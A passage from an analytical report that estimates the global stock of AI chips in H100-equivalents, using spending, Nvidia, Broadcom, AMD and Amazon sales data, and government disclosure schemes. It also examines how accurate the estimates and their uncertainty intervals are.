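The price per H100e can be calculated from Epoch AI's table. Chips sold in the third quarter of 2025 total 3.89 million H100e and cost $51.2 billion, an average of about $13,100 per H100e. But Nvidia's B300 cost $43,000, or $17,000 per H100e, while Google's seventh-generation TPU cost about $5,000 per H100e. According to Epoch AI, the TPU price is what Google pays its suppliers, and other buyers could not get it.

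The bottom of Naik's range, 10^22 16-bit FLOP/s, costs about $130 billion at the average price. At AI Impacts' 2015 price, the same number of operations per second would have cost $30 trillion, though that price was not for a format built for AI.

The calculation for 2026 is:

$1.019 trillion × 0.39 ÷ $13,100 ≈ 30 million H100e

For comparison, Epoch AI's table gives 9.7 million H100e for the first three quarters of 2025. If quarterly additions grow 2.5-fold a year, as Epoch AI found, the fourth quarter added about 4.9 million, bringing the year's total to roughly 14.5 million. Another year of growth at that rate gives 36 million for 2026. Epoch AI's *AI chips* also reports that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year. The same growth in 2026 would add about 34 million to the stock of 21 million at the end of 2025. The spending estimate is 10% to 17% lower than these two figures for 2026,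 which is close given that most of Epoch AI's own intervals span a factor of two.

Other reasonable inputs move the result by more than this difference:

| Inputs for 2026 | H100e bought |
|---|---|
| 39% for chips, at the B300's price of $17,000 | 23 million |
| 39% for chips, at the late-2025 average of $13,100 | 30 million |
| 39% for chips, at $9,700 (the average if prices keep falling at their recent pace) | 41 million |
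| 46% for chips, at $13,100 | 36 million |
| All investment, at $50,000 for a complete site | 20 million |

The price of $9,700 is what an H100e would cost on average if prices kept falling at their recent rate for one more year. The chips in the table for January 2022 to March 2023 cost $33,200 per H100e, so the average price fell by a factor of 2.5 in three years, or about 27% a year. Prices probably fell further in 2026, as Nvidia began selling its new Rubin generation of chips.

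The 46% share is based on Epoch AI's estimate that a typical large AI data centre costs $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, including $30 billion for computing equipment. Equipment is therefore 68% of the total, compared with 58% in Bernstein's figures. If chips make up the same proportion of equipment costs in both, their share of the total rises from 39% to 46%. Chips should take a smaller share of spending in a year of rapid construction than they do at a finished site, because companies pay for buildings and power systems before they install the chips.

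The last row uses a whole site's cost per H100e, so it needs no assumption about the share spent on chips. Epoch AI puts the Anthropic–Amazon data centre at New Carlisle at $35 billion for about 700,000 H100e, or $50,000 each. Bernstein's figure of $5.9 million for a rack of 72 GB200s is equivalent to $32,400 per H100e, which would give 31 million H100e. Both cost a little over $30 billion per gigawatt, but a gigawatt supports about 1.1 million H100e in GB200 racks and about 640,000 at New Carlisle, so an estimate based on one site depends on which chips its owner chose.

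Spending before 2026 gives a similar estimate. Goldman estimates that AI investment since 2022 will total about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2026, which leaves about $780 billion for the years before 2026. If 39% of that went on chips, the 21 million H100e that existed at the end of 2025 cost about $14,500 each. This is close to the late-2025 average, as expected, because most of the capacity was new.

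How long chips last hardly affects the 2026 figure. Lee and Greenbaum (2026), in *Tracking Trillions*, argue that small changes in how often companies replace AI chips could shift total spending by hundreds of billions of dollars. Replacing chips costs money without adding capacity, so replacements could eventually make spending a poor guide to growth. But there was still little to replace in 2026, since all the chips in Epoch AI's table for 2022 total about 280,000 H100e, or 1% of the estimated purchases for 2026.

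Nvidia's revenue can be used to check the chip share without using a price per H100e. Its data-centre business took in $107.6 billion in the quarter to 25 October 2026, 21% more than in the previous quarter (Tom's Hardware, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*, 2026). The two quarters total $196 billion, an annual rate of $393 billion. If chips and networking were 52% of Goldman's total, they would come to $530 billion, and Nvidia would have about 74% of that market. In Epoch AI's table for late 2025, Nvidia had 77% of chip spending. The similar percentages support Bernstein's shares, although Nvidia's revenue also includes ordinary processors.

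The spending and sales estimates rely partly on the same prices, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. For Nvidia, Epoch AI divides revenue by estimated prices to count the chips sold, and the spending calculation uses prices from the same table. If those prices are too high, both totals are too low. Comparing them is more useful for ruling out large errors in the number of chips. At late-2025 prices, 100 million H100e would have cost $1.3 trillion for the chips alone, more than Goldman's total for all AI investment in 2026.

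## Public records and why current totals are scarce

No statistical office or international body publishes a count of the world's computing machines, though China's government gives a total for China. An official worldwide count could be used to check estimates based on spending and sales without guessing at prices. Epoch AI's estimates for AI chips, public since January 2026, partly fill this gap with figures by maker, model and quarter. The last full count of computing hardware as a whole is still the one for 2007.

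### What companies keep to themselves

Chip designers report their revenue to investors, but Epoch AI finds that they do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell. Nvidia has given totals for two recent generations. Chips that a company designs for its own data centres are even harder to count, because they never appear as sales in its accounts. Epoch AI dates Google's TPUs using Broadcom's financial quarters, which do not match calendar quarters. It assumes that chips ship at a constant rate within each quarter, which dates some of them slightly too early when sales are rising.

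Cloud companies do not say how many chips they own or where they keep them. According to *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), most estimates put roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity in the United States, but nobody outside the companies knows the exact distribution. The companies tell even large customers little. Physicists on two experiments at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, needed to find large enough cloud regions when they looked into renting computers for their data. The *US ATLAS and US CMS HPC and Cloud Blueprint* (2023) says that the cloud companies' staff recommend regions "while not disclosing too many details".

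Companies rarely reveal how much of their hardware they use for AI, either. The OECD's *A blueprint for building national compute capacity for artificial intelligence* (2023) found only a few figures. Google put machine learning at less than 15% of its energy use from 2019 to 2021. A large, unnamed cloud provider estimated that AI made up 7–10% of its business customers' spending on computing. About 40% of that AI spending went on ordinary processors, so a count of AI chips would have missed some of the hardware used for AI. The 15% and 7–10% figures predate the chatbot boom and are probably far too low today.

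Some owners could not give a figure if asked. In a public survey by the OECD's expert group, 27% of respondents measured their AI computing capacity, 22% used some metrics irregularly, 31% did not measure it at all, and the rest did not know.

Market research firms compile figures, but they charge for them. When the UK investigated its cloud market, the investigators bought data from IDC and Synergy, the only two firms that could meet their specification. The data covered revenue, not numbers of machines. *Appendix D* of the investigation describes how the investigators combined revenues for about 70 companies, relying on their own understanding of each research firm's methods. They also had to clean up the list, because some of the companies turned out not to sell the services in question.

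Developers of AI models could fill part of the gap by naming the hardware they use. Ríos, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed*, looked for signs of training hardware in the 4,000 most downloaded models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They searched each model's description page, its code and any linked paper. A strong sign, such as a reference to Nvidia's programming software CUDA, could be enough to identify the hardware, and they used a language model to judge weaker signs. More than 40% of the models gave no sign of the chips used to train them, and 1,581 of 3,876 showed signs of Nvidia hardware.

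The Nvidia figure may be somewhat high, because a model whose code uses CUDA can run on Nvidia chips but may not have been trained on them. Closed models seem to be no better documented. Epoch AI's database of notable models lists training hardware for only 38% of them, and Ríos and colleagues infer that developers themselves reported it for even fewer. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, have both used chips from several suppliers, but neither reveals which chips trained which model. Even if developers named the chips, this would help more with estimating market shares than totals, which also requires knowing the number of chips.

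### What governments collect

The OECD concluded in its 2023 blueprint that no country had sufficient data on its own AI computing capacity. Such data is hard to collect partly because governments must decide which capacity belongs to their country. An American-owned data centre in Ireland could count as Irish or American, and a French firm may do most of its computing on rented machines abroad. If governments chose different rules, their combined totals would count some machines twice and miss others.

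Since then governments have set up or proposed several ways of collecting data. None would produce a public count of chips.

| Scheme | Information | Who receives it | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD map of cloud computing | AI chip models on offer in each cloud zone | The OECD, from the providers' public systems | Yes, without chip numbers |
| US cluster reports (ordered 2023, revoked 2025) | Location and computing power of large clusters | US Commerce Department | No |
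| EU data-centre reports | Power, energy, water and server capacity | A European database | Only as totals for countries and the EU |
| US export rule (November 2026) | Licence applications and checks on data centres' customers | US Commerce Department and exporters | No |
| Malaysian law (planned) | Electricity use and imports of controlled GPUs | Malaysian government | Still in draft |
| US bill H.R. 9183 (not law) | Environmental impacts of large AI data centres | US Environmental Protection Agency | Yes, except for confidential business information |

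The OECD's map does not require cooperation, because its staff query the systems through which customers order cloud services and note which chips each zone offers. According to the OECD's method page, *AI compute*, a zone's rating depends on the best chip available there, so a zone with a handful of A100s gets the same top rating as one with 50,000 B300s. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* describes a 2023 pilot in which researchers found 187 cloud regions in 39 economies. Only 13 OECD countries had public cloud hardware suited to training advanced models, and four more had hardware suited only to running them. The map helps identify countries with no AI hardware to rent, but it leaves out private clusters and cannot be turned into a total.

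The United States came closer to a register of large clusters. Executive Order 14110 (Federal Register, 2023) required the Commerce Department to make owners report the existence, location and total computing power of any cluster that could perform 10^20 operations per second. The order did not specify a number format, so the threshold could mean about 50,000 H100s at their 8-bit speed or 100,000 at their 16-bit speed.

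In the Federal Register (2024), the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed quarterly reports. It thought that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters. BIS had already sent a compulsory survey to AI developers in January 2024, so the US government probably holds partial figures for that date. The Defense Production Act bars publication of both the survey responses and the proposed reports unless the president decides that secrecy would harm national defence. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, and with it the instruction behind the proposed rule.

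Since 2024, EU law has required data centres whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts to send a yearly report to a European database. The report includes a measure of server capacity, but operators do not have to list their AI chips. The European Commission publishes national and EU totals but keeps the figures for individual sites confidential.

The US export rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 uses a measure of computing capacity. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre that gives companies based in China, and some other countries, access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is speed multiplied by bit width. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) equates this threshold to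 about 750 H100s. Exporters must also keep records of how the data centre checks who owns its customers. US law generally keeps licence applications confidential, and a data centre with no customers based in those countries need not report its capacity under this rule, however large it is.

Another US rule, which covers sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China, appeared in the Federal Register in January 2026. It requires exporters to certify that the United States has a sufficient supply of the chip, but this certification does not provide a count. Congress is also considering the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of tracking their location, according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). That could eventually give officials a good picture of American chips abroad, but it would not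 cover chips that stay in the United States.

Malaysia's plan comes closest to requiring a count of chips. The Vanguard USA's *Malaysia Plans Law on Data Center GPU and Power Disclosure* (2026) reports that data centres would have to disclose their electricity use and the number of GPUs they import. According to The Straits Times' *Not all data centres need to declare GPUs under new US rule* (2026), the requirement covers only GPUs under US export controls, and the government expects to bring a data-centre bill to parliament in 2027. The minister has not said whether operators must name the model of each GPU. Without that information, a count would be hard to convert into capacity, because one GB200 has about as much computing capacity as eight A100s.

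The computing capacity that a megawatt supports depends on the chips, so electricity use alone would not be enough to calculate it. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes H.R. 9183, a US bill on AI's environmental impacts that would cover AI data centres above 50 megawatts. If the bill passed, its public reports could give researchers a list of large sites and perhaps their energy use, from which they would still have to estimate the number of chips.

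### How quickly a total becomes outdated

Even a perfect count would soon be out of date. Quarterly additions of AI chips double about every nine months, so a two-year-old quarterly figure is too low by a factor of 2^(24/9), or about six. The total stock is growing faster than quarterly additions, so a total of the same age is even further off.

| Age of the figure | Quarterly additions of AI chips (doubling in 9 months) | Stock of AI chips (3.3-fold a year) | General-purpose computers (61% a year, the rate up to 2007) |
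|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 times too low | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 6 months | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.3 |
| 1 year | 2.5 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| 2 years | 6.3 | 10.9 | 2.6 |
| 3 years | 16 | 36 | 4.2 |

Most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals extend by a factor of about 1.5 on either side of the central estimate. The stock grows by that much in four months, so the age of a four-month-old figure matters as much as its margin of error. When Epoch AI announced its database in January 2026, it put the stock at more than 15 million H100e, but its later figures imply about 21 million for the end of 2025. A lag of one quarter would explain most of the difference.

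Official work is usually much slower than that. The OECD's 2023 pilot appeared in a paper published in 2025, by which time the stock of AI chips had probably grown about elevenfold. Even if BIS's January 2024 survey had counted every AI chip in the world, its total would now be about 30 times too low.

Forecasters can update an old total by applying a growth rate, but uncertainty about that rate adds error. If computing capacity might have grown either 2.5-fold or 3.3-fold a year, an estimate updated from a two-year-old total would be uncertain by a factor of 1.7, even if the old total were exact.

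### Reasons for secrecy and for disclosure

Companies treat their computing capacity as a trade secret because rivals could use it to judge how large a model a company can train or how many customers it can serve. Contracts also limit disclosure. Royce Tan, an analyst at MBSB Research, told The Straits Times that most Malaysian data center operators had signed confidentiality agreements with their clients. Some operators rent out only the building and its power, and may not know who ultimately uses the chips.

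The government cites security as its reason for keeping this information confidential. BIS called the information in its proposed reports "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to store it. A list of the largest clusters, with their locations and computing power, would interest a foreign military or a thief.

Cloud companies probably also keep these figures private to protect their bargaining position with suppliers. A company that published its chip stock and its plans would show Nvidia how badly it needed the next delivery. This motive is inferred from how the market works, and the evidence for it is weaker than for the other two.

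The case for disclosure is mostly about policy. The OECD's *Measuring compute capacity* warns that without agreed measures, governments may make poor decisions about AI. The Tony Blair Institute's *State of Compute Access 2024* found that few leaders knew what computing capacity their countries had. Ríos and colleagues add a technical argument. They cite an Epoch AI test in which one model's accuracy on hard science questions ranged from about 0% to 85% depending on which company ran it. They think the hardware was partly responsible. That is a good reason to name the chips used in a test, but not a reason for anyone to reveal how many chips they own.

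A world total would reveal much less than a list of sites, so it could meet most of the need without the security risk. Some of the commercial objection would remain, because a few companies own much of the hardware and each could subtract its own share from the total to better estimate what its rivals have. Publishing the total a year late would protect current plans, but by then actual capacity would be 3.3 times the published figure. Researchers could still use it to check their past estimates, which they now test mainly against other estimates.

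## Estimates from chip revenue and shipments since 2022

Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group turns chip companies' accounts into numbers of chips. For each chip and quarter, the basic calculation is:

chips sold = revenue from AI chips × this chip's share of the revenue ÷ average price

Company accounts give the revenue fairly precisely, but the shares and prices depend on executives' remarks, press reports and analysts' estimates. Companies also disclose different things, so Epoch AI has a separate method for each chip designer. Adding up every row of Epoch AI's table from late January 2026 gives 18.1 million H100e:

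| Designer | H100e sold, 2022 to late 2025 | Share | Main evidence in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11.4 million | 63% | Nvidia's revenue and reported prices |
| Google | 3.1 million | 17% | Broadcom's revenue and modelled prices |
| Amazon | 1.9 million | 10% | Chips in two large data centres |
| AMD | 1.0 million | 6% | Partial revenue figures and reported prices |
| Huawei | 0.7 million | 4% | Outside analysts' counts |

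### Nvidia

Nvidia divides its data-centre revenue into compute and networking. Compute revenue totalled $263.5 billion between February 2022 and October 2025. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this was for hardware and the rest for software and cloud services.

Nvidia does not regularly split compute revenue by chip, so the split comes from what its executives tell investors. For example, they said that Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200 and B300, brought in $11 billion in the quarter from 28 October 2024 to 26 January 2025. At $37,000 each, that is about 297,000 chips. The quarter had 71% of its days in 2024, so if sales were constant, about 211,000 of the chips were sold that year. Epoch AI's table lists 201,198 for the last quarter of 2024.

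Prices are harder to estimate because Nvidia publishes no price list and many customers buy the chips inside complete servers. Analysts estimate that a rack of 72 GB200s costs $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. Part of that pays for networking, which Nvidia reports separately, and part may go to other companies that assemble the servers. Epoch AI therefore uses a lower range of $33,000 to $42,000 per GPU, and calls its method for choosing that range "somewhat unprincipled".

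Epoch AI uses Monte Carlo simulation to carry such ranges through to the result. A computer draws a price, a revenue split and the other uncertain inputs at random from their ranges, calculates the number of chips, and repeats this many times. The estimate is the median result, and the 90% interval leaves out the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of results.

For the third quarter of 2024, this gives 791,332 H100s and H200s, with an interval of 675,899 to 930,021. The top of the interval is 1.38 times the bottom. The top of that year's price range, $25,000 to $32,000, is 1.28 times the bottom, so price is the largest source of uncertainty. The method captures only the uncertainty in its input ranges, so if the true price lay outside its range, more sampling would not reveal it.

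### Nvidia's own count

In late 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gave figures that can check the model. Nvidia had sold 4 million Hoppers, the generation that includes the H100 and H200, for $100 billion by October 2025, leaving out sales to China. That is $25,000 each. But when Epoch AI multiplied each quarter's compute revenue by Hopper's share, it got about $126 billion for the same chips. The number of chips then depends on the price:

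- $126 billion ÷ $30,000 = 4.2 million
- $126 billion ÷ $25,000 = 5.0 million

Rounding would not turn 5 million into 4 million, so Epoch AI concluded that Nvidia had earned closer to $30,000 per chip. The other $26 billion could come partly from rounding, partly from the server components that Nvidia sells with its chips, and partly from other chip generations. The L40, a cheaper data-centre GPU that the model leaves out, probably explains little of it, since one analyst expected L40 sales of only $2–3 billion in 2023.

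In its final form the model gives 4.3 million Hoppers, 8% more than Huang's figure, and 2.54 million Blackwells, 15% fewer than the 3 million he reported. (Huang actually said 6 million Blackwells, but he was counting the two pieces of silicon in each GPU separately.)

The Hopper result is a weak test because Epoch AI had already used Huang's figure to adjust its prices for 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records a further adjustment in January 2026, after the group found a bug that had made those prices higher than intended. Fixing it produced more Hoppers than Nvidia said it had sold, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions, and the total barely changed. In effect, the Hopper count now comes from Nvidia's statement, and the revenue model mainly determines how those chips are distributed over time.

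The Blackwell count is a better test. The model estimates too many Hoppers and too few Blackwells, so it may assign too much revenue to the older generation. The extra 300,000 Hoppers account for about $9 billion in revenue. At an average Blackwell price of about $39,000, that would be 230,000 more Blackwells, or half the gap. Slightly lower Blackwell prices could explain the rest.

The two errors do not cancel when measured in H100e, because one Blackwell counts as about 2.5 Hoppers. If Huang's figures are exact, the model's total for Nvidia is about 0.9 million H100e (8%) too low.

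### Google's TPUs

Google's accounts show no TPU sales, so Epoch AI starts from the revenue of Broadcom, which turns Google's designs into finished chips. For Broadcom's 2024 financial year, the group calculated Google's spending as follows:

1. Broadcom earned $12.2 billion from AI semiconductors.
2. Its executives said that custom AI chips made up roughly 65–70% of this and networking the rest, which gives $8–8.5 billion for the chips.
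3. Meta, the other main customer, spent $987 million, which leaves $7–7.5 billion for Google.

Meta's figure is public only because Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, sits on Meta's board. Broadcom's AI revenue of $20 billion in 2025 implies about $13 billion from custom chips. Epoch AI estimates Google's share at about $12 billion, based on analysts' estimates and the growth in Google's capital spending.

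Neither company publishes the price of a TPU, so Epoch AI estimates what each one costs to make. It adds up the cost of the processor silicon, the memory, the packaging that joins them, and the circuit board, power parts and testing. Then it adds Broadcom's profit:

price = production cost ÷ (1 − profit margin)

A seventh-generation TPU costs Broadcom an estimated $4,600 to $5,500. Broadcom's margin is probably about 60%, within a range of 50–65%, which gives a median price of $12,000. A 65% margin implies a price 43% higher than a 50% margin does, so the same revenue represents 30% fewer chips. Outside estimates of the price run from $8,000 to $13,000.

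Capacity depends even more on which generation Google was buying. The table shows what $12 billion would have bought if Google had spent all of it on one kind of chip at Epoch AI's median prices.

| TPU | Price | Chips | Capacity (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| v5e | $2,700 | 4.4 million | 0.9 million |
| v5p | $6,000 | 2.0 million | 0.9 million |
| v6e | $4,100 | 2.9 million | 2.7 million |
| v7 (seventh generation) | $12,000 | 1.0 million | 2.3 million |

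Google's v6e TPU provides three times as much computing speed per dollar as its v5e. In January 2026, after advice from experts, Epoch AI changed its assumptions about how quickly Google moves from one generation to the next. It also slightly lowered its estimate of Broadcom's margins. Although no company had disclosed a new sales figure, the estimated capacity of all TPUs rose by 36%, while the estimated number of chips rose by only 5% and their cost by 3%.

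*Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a capacity of 2 million H100e. The growth it reports implies second-quarter shipments of about 485,000 chips and 1 million H100e. Epoch AI's January table lists 781,000 TPUs for the third quarter of 2025, with a capacity of 0.8 million H100e. Unless Epoch AI has since revised that figure, Broadcom shipped about as many chips as a year earlier, but with 2.5 times the capacity.

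*Google TPU Volume Could Triple to 8.8 Million by 2027* (Duprey, 2026) reports a forecast that implies a starting level of about 2.9 million TPUs a year. This roughly agrees with the rate of 3.2 million a year that another source gives for the third quarter of 2026.

Broadcom's accounts have also become harder to interpret. The Japanese business magazine Toyo Keizai reports in *半導体大手ブロードコム決算に見る｢AI計算資源｣の主役交代 カスタムチップが性能でもGPUを凌駕* that Anthropic overtook Google as Broadcom's largest customer in the quarter from May to July 2026. Broadcom now has six customers for custom chips, and OpenAI's first chip began shipping that quarter. AI semiconductor revenue was $16.7 billion, including $12.2 billion (73%) from custom chips. That is as much as Google spent with Broadcom in the whole of the 2025 financial year.

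If the full $12.2 billion had been spent on the 800,000 TPUs, each would have cost about $15,200, well above the $12,000 that Epoch AI estimated Google pays. Some of the money went to other companies' chips, and Anthropic may pay more per TPU than Google does, but the size of each effect is unknown.

A TPU count based on Broadcom's figures may no longer cover every chip. Tom's Hardware's *Inside Google's TPU V8 strategy, delivering two chips for two crucial tasks* reports that MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, has joined Broadcom as Google's partner on the eighth generation of TPUs.

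### AMD, Amazon and Cambricon

AMD reports revenue from AI chips and ordinary server processors as a single figure. It has said that AI chips brought in more than $5 billion in 2024 and that its MI300 series passed $1 billion in the second quarter of that year. Epoch AI uses these numbers to estimate the other quarters, and its estimate of the AI share of data-centre revenue rises from about 30% to 47% over the year. It has no comparable figure for 2025, so it infers the share from executives' remarks about export controls and demand. It gives the share for the third quarter of 2025 as 35–50% in one place and 40–53% in another.

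AMD's prices are uncertain too, with a range of $10,000 to $20,000 for one chip, the MI325X. Epoch AI assumes that sales of the MI300A, the chip in the El Capitan supercomputer, fell after the third quarter of 2024, but its table of results shows the highest sales in the fourth. AMD accounts for about 6% of the world total, so doubling its figure would raise that total by only about 6%.

Amazon's Trainium chips go into its own data centres, and no supplier's accounts show how many there are. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) instead bases its estimate on two Amazon sites that serve Anthropic. Satellite images and Amazon's statements suggested that these sites would have 1.3 million Trainium2s by January 2026. The paper estimates that this was about half of all Trainium2s, which gives a total of 2.5 million and a plausible range of 2 to 3 million.

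On 5 February 2026, Amazon announced that more than 1.4 million Trainium2 chips had "landed". This could mean that the chips had arrived or that they were already working, and the announcement came five weeks after the end of 2025. Epoch AI thinks these ambiguities might add an error of about 10%. In March, it cut its estimate from 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million. The low end of its old range was more than 40% above the new estimate.

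Both steps of the original reasoning overstated the total. Epoch AI now estimates that the two sites had about 1 million chips at the end of 2025, roughly three-quarters of 1.4 million, not half. A reworked calculation that does not use Amazon's announcement gives 1.9 million, with a 90% interval of 1.3 to 2.7 million. The true figure would have been near the bottom of that interval.

Morgan Stanley had come closer a year earlier with a different method. It forecast 1.1 to 1.4 million Trainium2s for 2025 from the packaging capacity that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures most AI chips, had set aside for Amazon. You et al. thought this looked like an underestimate. Epoch AI's current figures are 1.1 million for 2025 and 300,000 for 2024.

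The number of older Amazon chips is still very uncertain. Epoch AI estimates 200,000 to 1 million for 2024. These chips are about 30% as fast as a Trainium2, so even a million of them would add just 0.2 million H100e.

For Huawei, Epoch AI combines estimates from outside analysts, who disagree about its volumes. Cambricon, a smaller Chinese designer added to the database after January, is unusual because its annual report gives the number of chips it sold, which was 117,436 in 2025. Some of these were cheap chips for small devices. Epoch AI uses the revenue from these to estimate how many were sold, and subtracts them to get about 110,000 AI chips.

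At 0.26 H100e each, those chips amount to about 29,000 H100e. Their speed is less certain than their number because public specifications for the chip vary, so this estimate could be wrong even if the unit count is exact.

### Whether the intervals were wide enough

For three groups of chips, one can compare an early estimate and its range with a figure from the company. Each Nvidia range in the table runs from the sum of the quarterly intervals' low ends to the sum of their high ends.

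| Chips | Estimate | Range | Company's figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (H100 and H200) | 4.3 million | 3.6–5.1 million | 4 million |
| Blackwell | 2.54 million | 2.17–2.97 million | 3 million |
| Trainium2 | 2.5 million | 2–3 million | 1.4 million |

Adding the ends of the quarterly ranges gives the widest possible range, because it assumes that the model is wrong in the same direction every quarter. Nvidia's figure of 3 million Blackwells is just outside even this range. If the errors in different quarters were independent, the top of the range would be about 2.7 million. The errors are probably partly correlated, since a price estimate that is too high in one quarter is likely to be too high in the next.

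The Blackwell interval could still be right if the six million pieces of silicon were 5.5 million rounded up, which would mean 2.75 million GPUs. However, Epoch AI thinks the head of a listed company would be more likely to round down.

If all three ranges were sound 90% intervals, two or more misses would occur only about 3% of the time. But this is weak evidence, because You et al. called the Trainium2 range plausible without giving it a probability, and the Hopper estimate had already drawn on Nvidia's statement. Epoch AI had said it was least confident about Amazon and most confident about Nvidia, and its errors were largest for Amazon and smallest for Nvidia.

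The intervals for the most important chips are narrower than the usual factor of two. For Blackwell, the high end is about 1.37 times the low end. The January interval for v6e TPUs in the third quarter of 2025 runs from 23% below the estimate to 26% above it. This interval looks too narrow, because Epoch AI had just changed its estimate of total TPU capacity by 36%.

The largest errors came from assumptions that the intervals did not fully reflect, such as the share of Trainium2s at two sites or the date when Google switched chip generations. A wider price range would not have corrected either one. New chip generations raise the same problem. Epoch AI notes that Nvidia had not yet recorded any Rubin sales in the quarter that ended in July 2026, so there was little history for estimating the chips' prices or their share of revenue.

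The estimated total was more accurate than the estimates for individual chip types. If the companies' figures were taken as exact, the estimate for Blackwell would rise by 1.2 million H100e, while those for Hopper and Trainium2 would fall by 0.3 million and 0.7 million. The net change would be about 0.1 million in a total of 18.1 million. This is partly luck, because the method doesn't ensure that errors about Amazon's chips offset errors about Nvidia's.

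### Reconciling the totals

Published totals for roughly the same stock range from 15 to 20 million H100e. Most of the difference comes from the dates they cover.

| Source | Total (H100e) | Sales covered |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's launch, 8 January 2026 | More than 15 million | Probably to September 2025 |
| Sum of Epoch AI's table, late January 2026 | 18.1 million | Nvidia and Google to about the end of October 2025, AMD to September, Amazon and Huawei to December |
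| Stanford University's AI Index, 2026 | 17.1 million | Probably the same incomplete period |
| Epoch AI's later method page | About 20 million | To December 2025 |

Epoch AI's launch announcement gave a figure of "more than 15 million" H100 equivalents (H100e) but no closing date for it. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* dates the figure to 8 January. The late-January table adds up to 16.5 million H100e by the end of September 2025, or 15.8 million without the 36% increase in TPU capacity that came three weeks after the launch. The lower total fits the announced figure well.

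Removing the TPU increase from the full table's 18.1 million gives 17.3 million, close to the AI Index's 17.1 million. Keeping that increase and applying the later cut to Trainium2 also gives 17.3 million.

The difference between 17.3 million and 20 million is mostly due to weeks missing from the January table, which contains no Nvidia sales after 26 October 2025, no Google purchases after 2 November and no AMD sales after September. At the third quarter's pace, those weeks would add 2.4 million H100e and bring the total to 19.7 million. Sales were still growing, so the true figure was probably a little higher. The 21 million implied by Epoch AI's separate count of GB200s and GB300s is also consistent with the table.

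Epoch AI's headline findings for late 2026 include growth rates and shipments, but no new total. After the Trainium2 cut, the stock at the end of September 2025 was about 16 million H100e. At the 2.6-fold annual growth that Epoch AI found, it would have reached roughly 42 million by the end of September 2026.

Adding up quarterly sales gives almost the same answer. Epoch AI found that sales grew 2.5-fold a year. At that rate, starting from 3.7 million H100e in the third quarter of 2025, the next four quarters would add 27 million and bring the total stock to 43 million. One more quarter at that rate would bring it to about 55 million by the end of 2026. Both calculations rely on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement shows that the published growth rates and totals are consistent but doesn't show that they are accurate.

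### What the database leaves out

Epoch AI has not measured the computing capacity of the AI chips it does not cover, but it thinks they make up less than 10% of the world's AI computing capacity. It bases this on research on individual companies, which it describes as limited and shallow in most cases; on estimates of component supply, which it also compiles separately; and on the expectation that it would have heard about any other designer as large as AMD.

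The available numbers suggest that the limit was generous for 2025:

| Left out | What is known |
|---|---|
| Meta's own chips | "Hundreds of thousands" in use by March 2026, mostly older models much slower than an H100 |
| Microsoft's own chips | Some in use, number unknown |
| Intel's Gaudi 3 | Target of 200,000 to 250,000 for 2025, at about 1 H100e each; Intel probably missed it |
| Groq | Expected revenue of $500 million in 2025 |
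| Cerebras and SambaNova | Little or no public information on shipments |
| Amazon's Trainium3 | An early forecast of about 180,000 made in 2025 |

If Meta had 900,000 chips, each equal to a fifth of an H100, they would come to 180,000 H100e. Intel would add 250,000 if it met the top of its target, and Groq would add 38,000 if its customers paid $13,100 per H100e, the average in Epoch AI's table for late 2025. Together these would make up about 2% of a stock of 20 million H100e. Microsoft and the other companies without figures would have to supply another 1.5 million to bring the total to 10%. That seems unlikely, as Epoch AI reports that Meta and Microsoft both produce far fewer chips than Google and Amazon.

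The limit is less certain for 2026, now that OpenAI has its own chip and Meta has a new generation of its chips. Broadcom's accounts also combine revenue from OpenAI's chip with revenue from TPUs. If Epoch AI assigned too much of that revenue to TPUs, the total would already include part of OpenAI's capacity under Google's name.

Epoch AI leaves out gaming GPUs, chips for cars and professional graphics cards. Nvidia earns much less from these than from AI chips, since data-centre products have brought in close to 90% of its revenue in recent years.

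The missing early sales and the L40 also make the total slightly too low, while ignoring retired chips makes it slightly too high.

### Other estimates

*Narrative* (2026), from the market research firm TechInsights, estimates the market for AI processors and accelerator cards at $58 billion in the third quarter of 2025. The chips in Epoch AI's table for that quarter cost $51 billion. The 13% gap is in the expected direction, since TechInsights also counts some ordinary processors. But the two spending estimates can agree even if both firms are wrong about the number of chips.

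Analysts also estimated that in 2024 Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s, a chip it designed for the Chinese market. Epoch AI's table lists 963,000. The match is not independent evidence, because Epoch AI based its H20 price range partly on the same press reports.

The Taiwanese broker Fubon put Nvidia's total volume for 2026 at 8.2 million data-centre GPUs, according to a research note cited in TechSpot's *Google plans to produce up to 15 million AI chips by 2028*, which labels its story a rumour. Epoch AI's method offers a rough comparison. Nvidia's data-centre business took in $196 billion in the two quarters to October 2026. If 82.5% of that was compute revenue and each GPU cost $43,000, the price of a B300, Nvidia sold about 3.8 million GPUs in six months, an annual rate of about 7.5 million.

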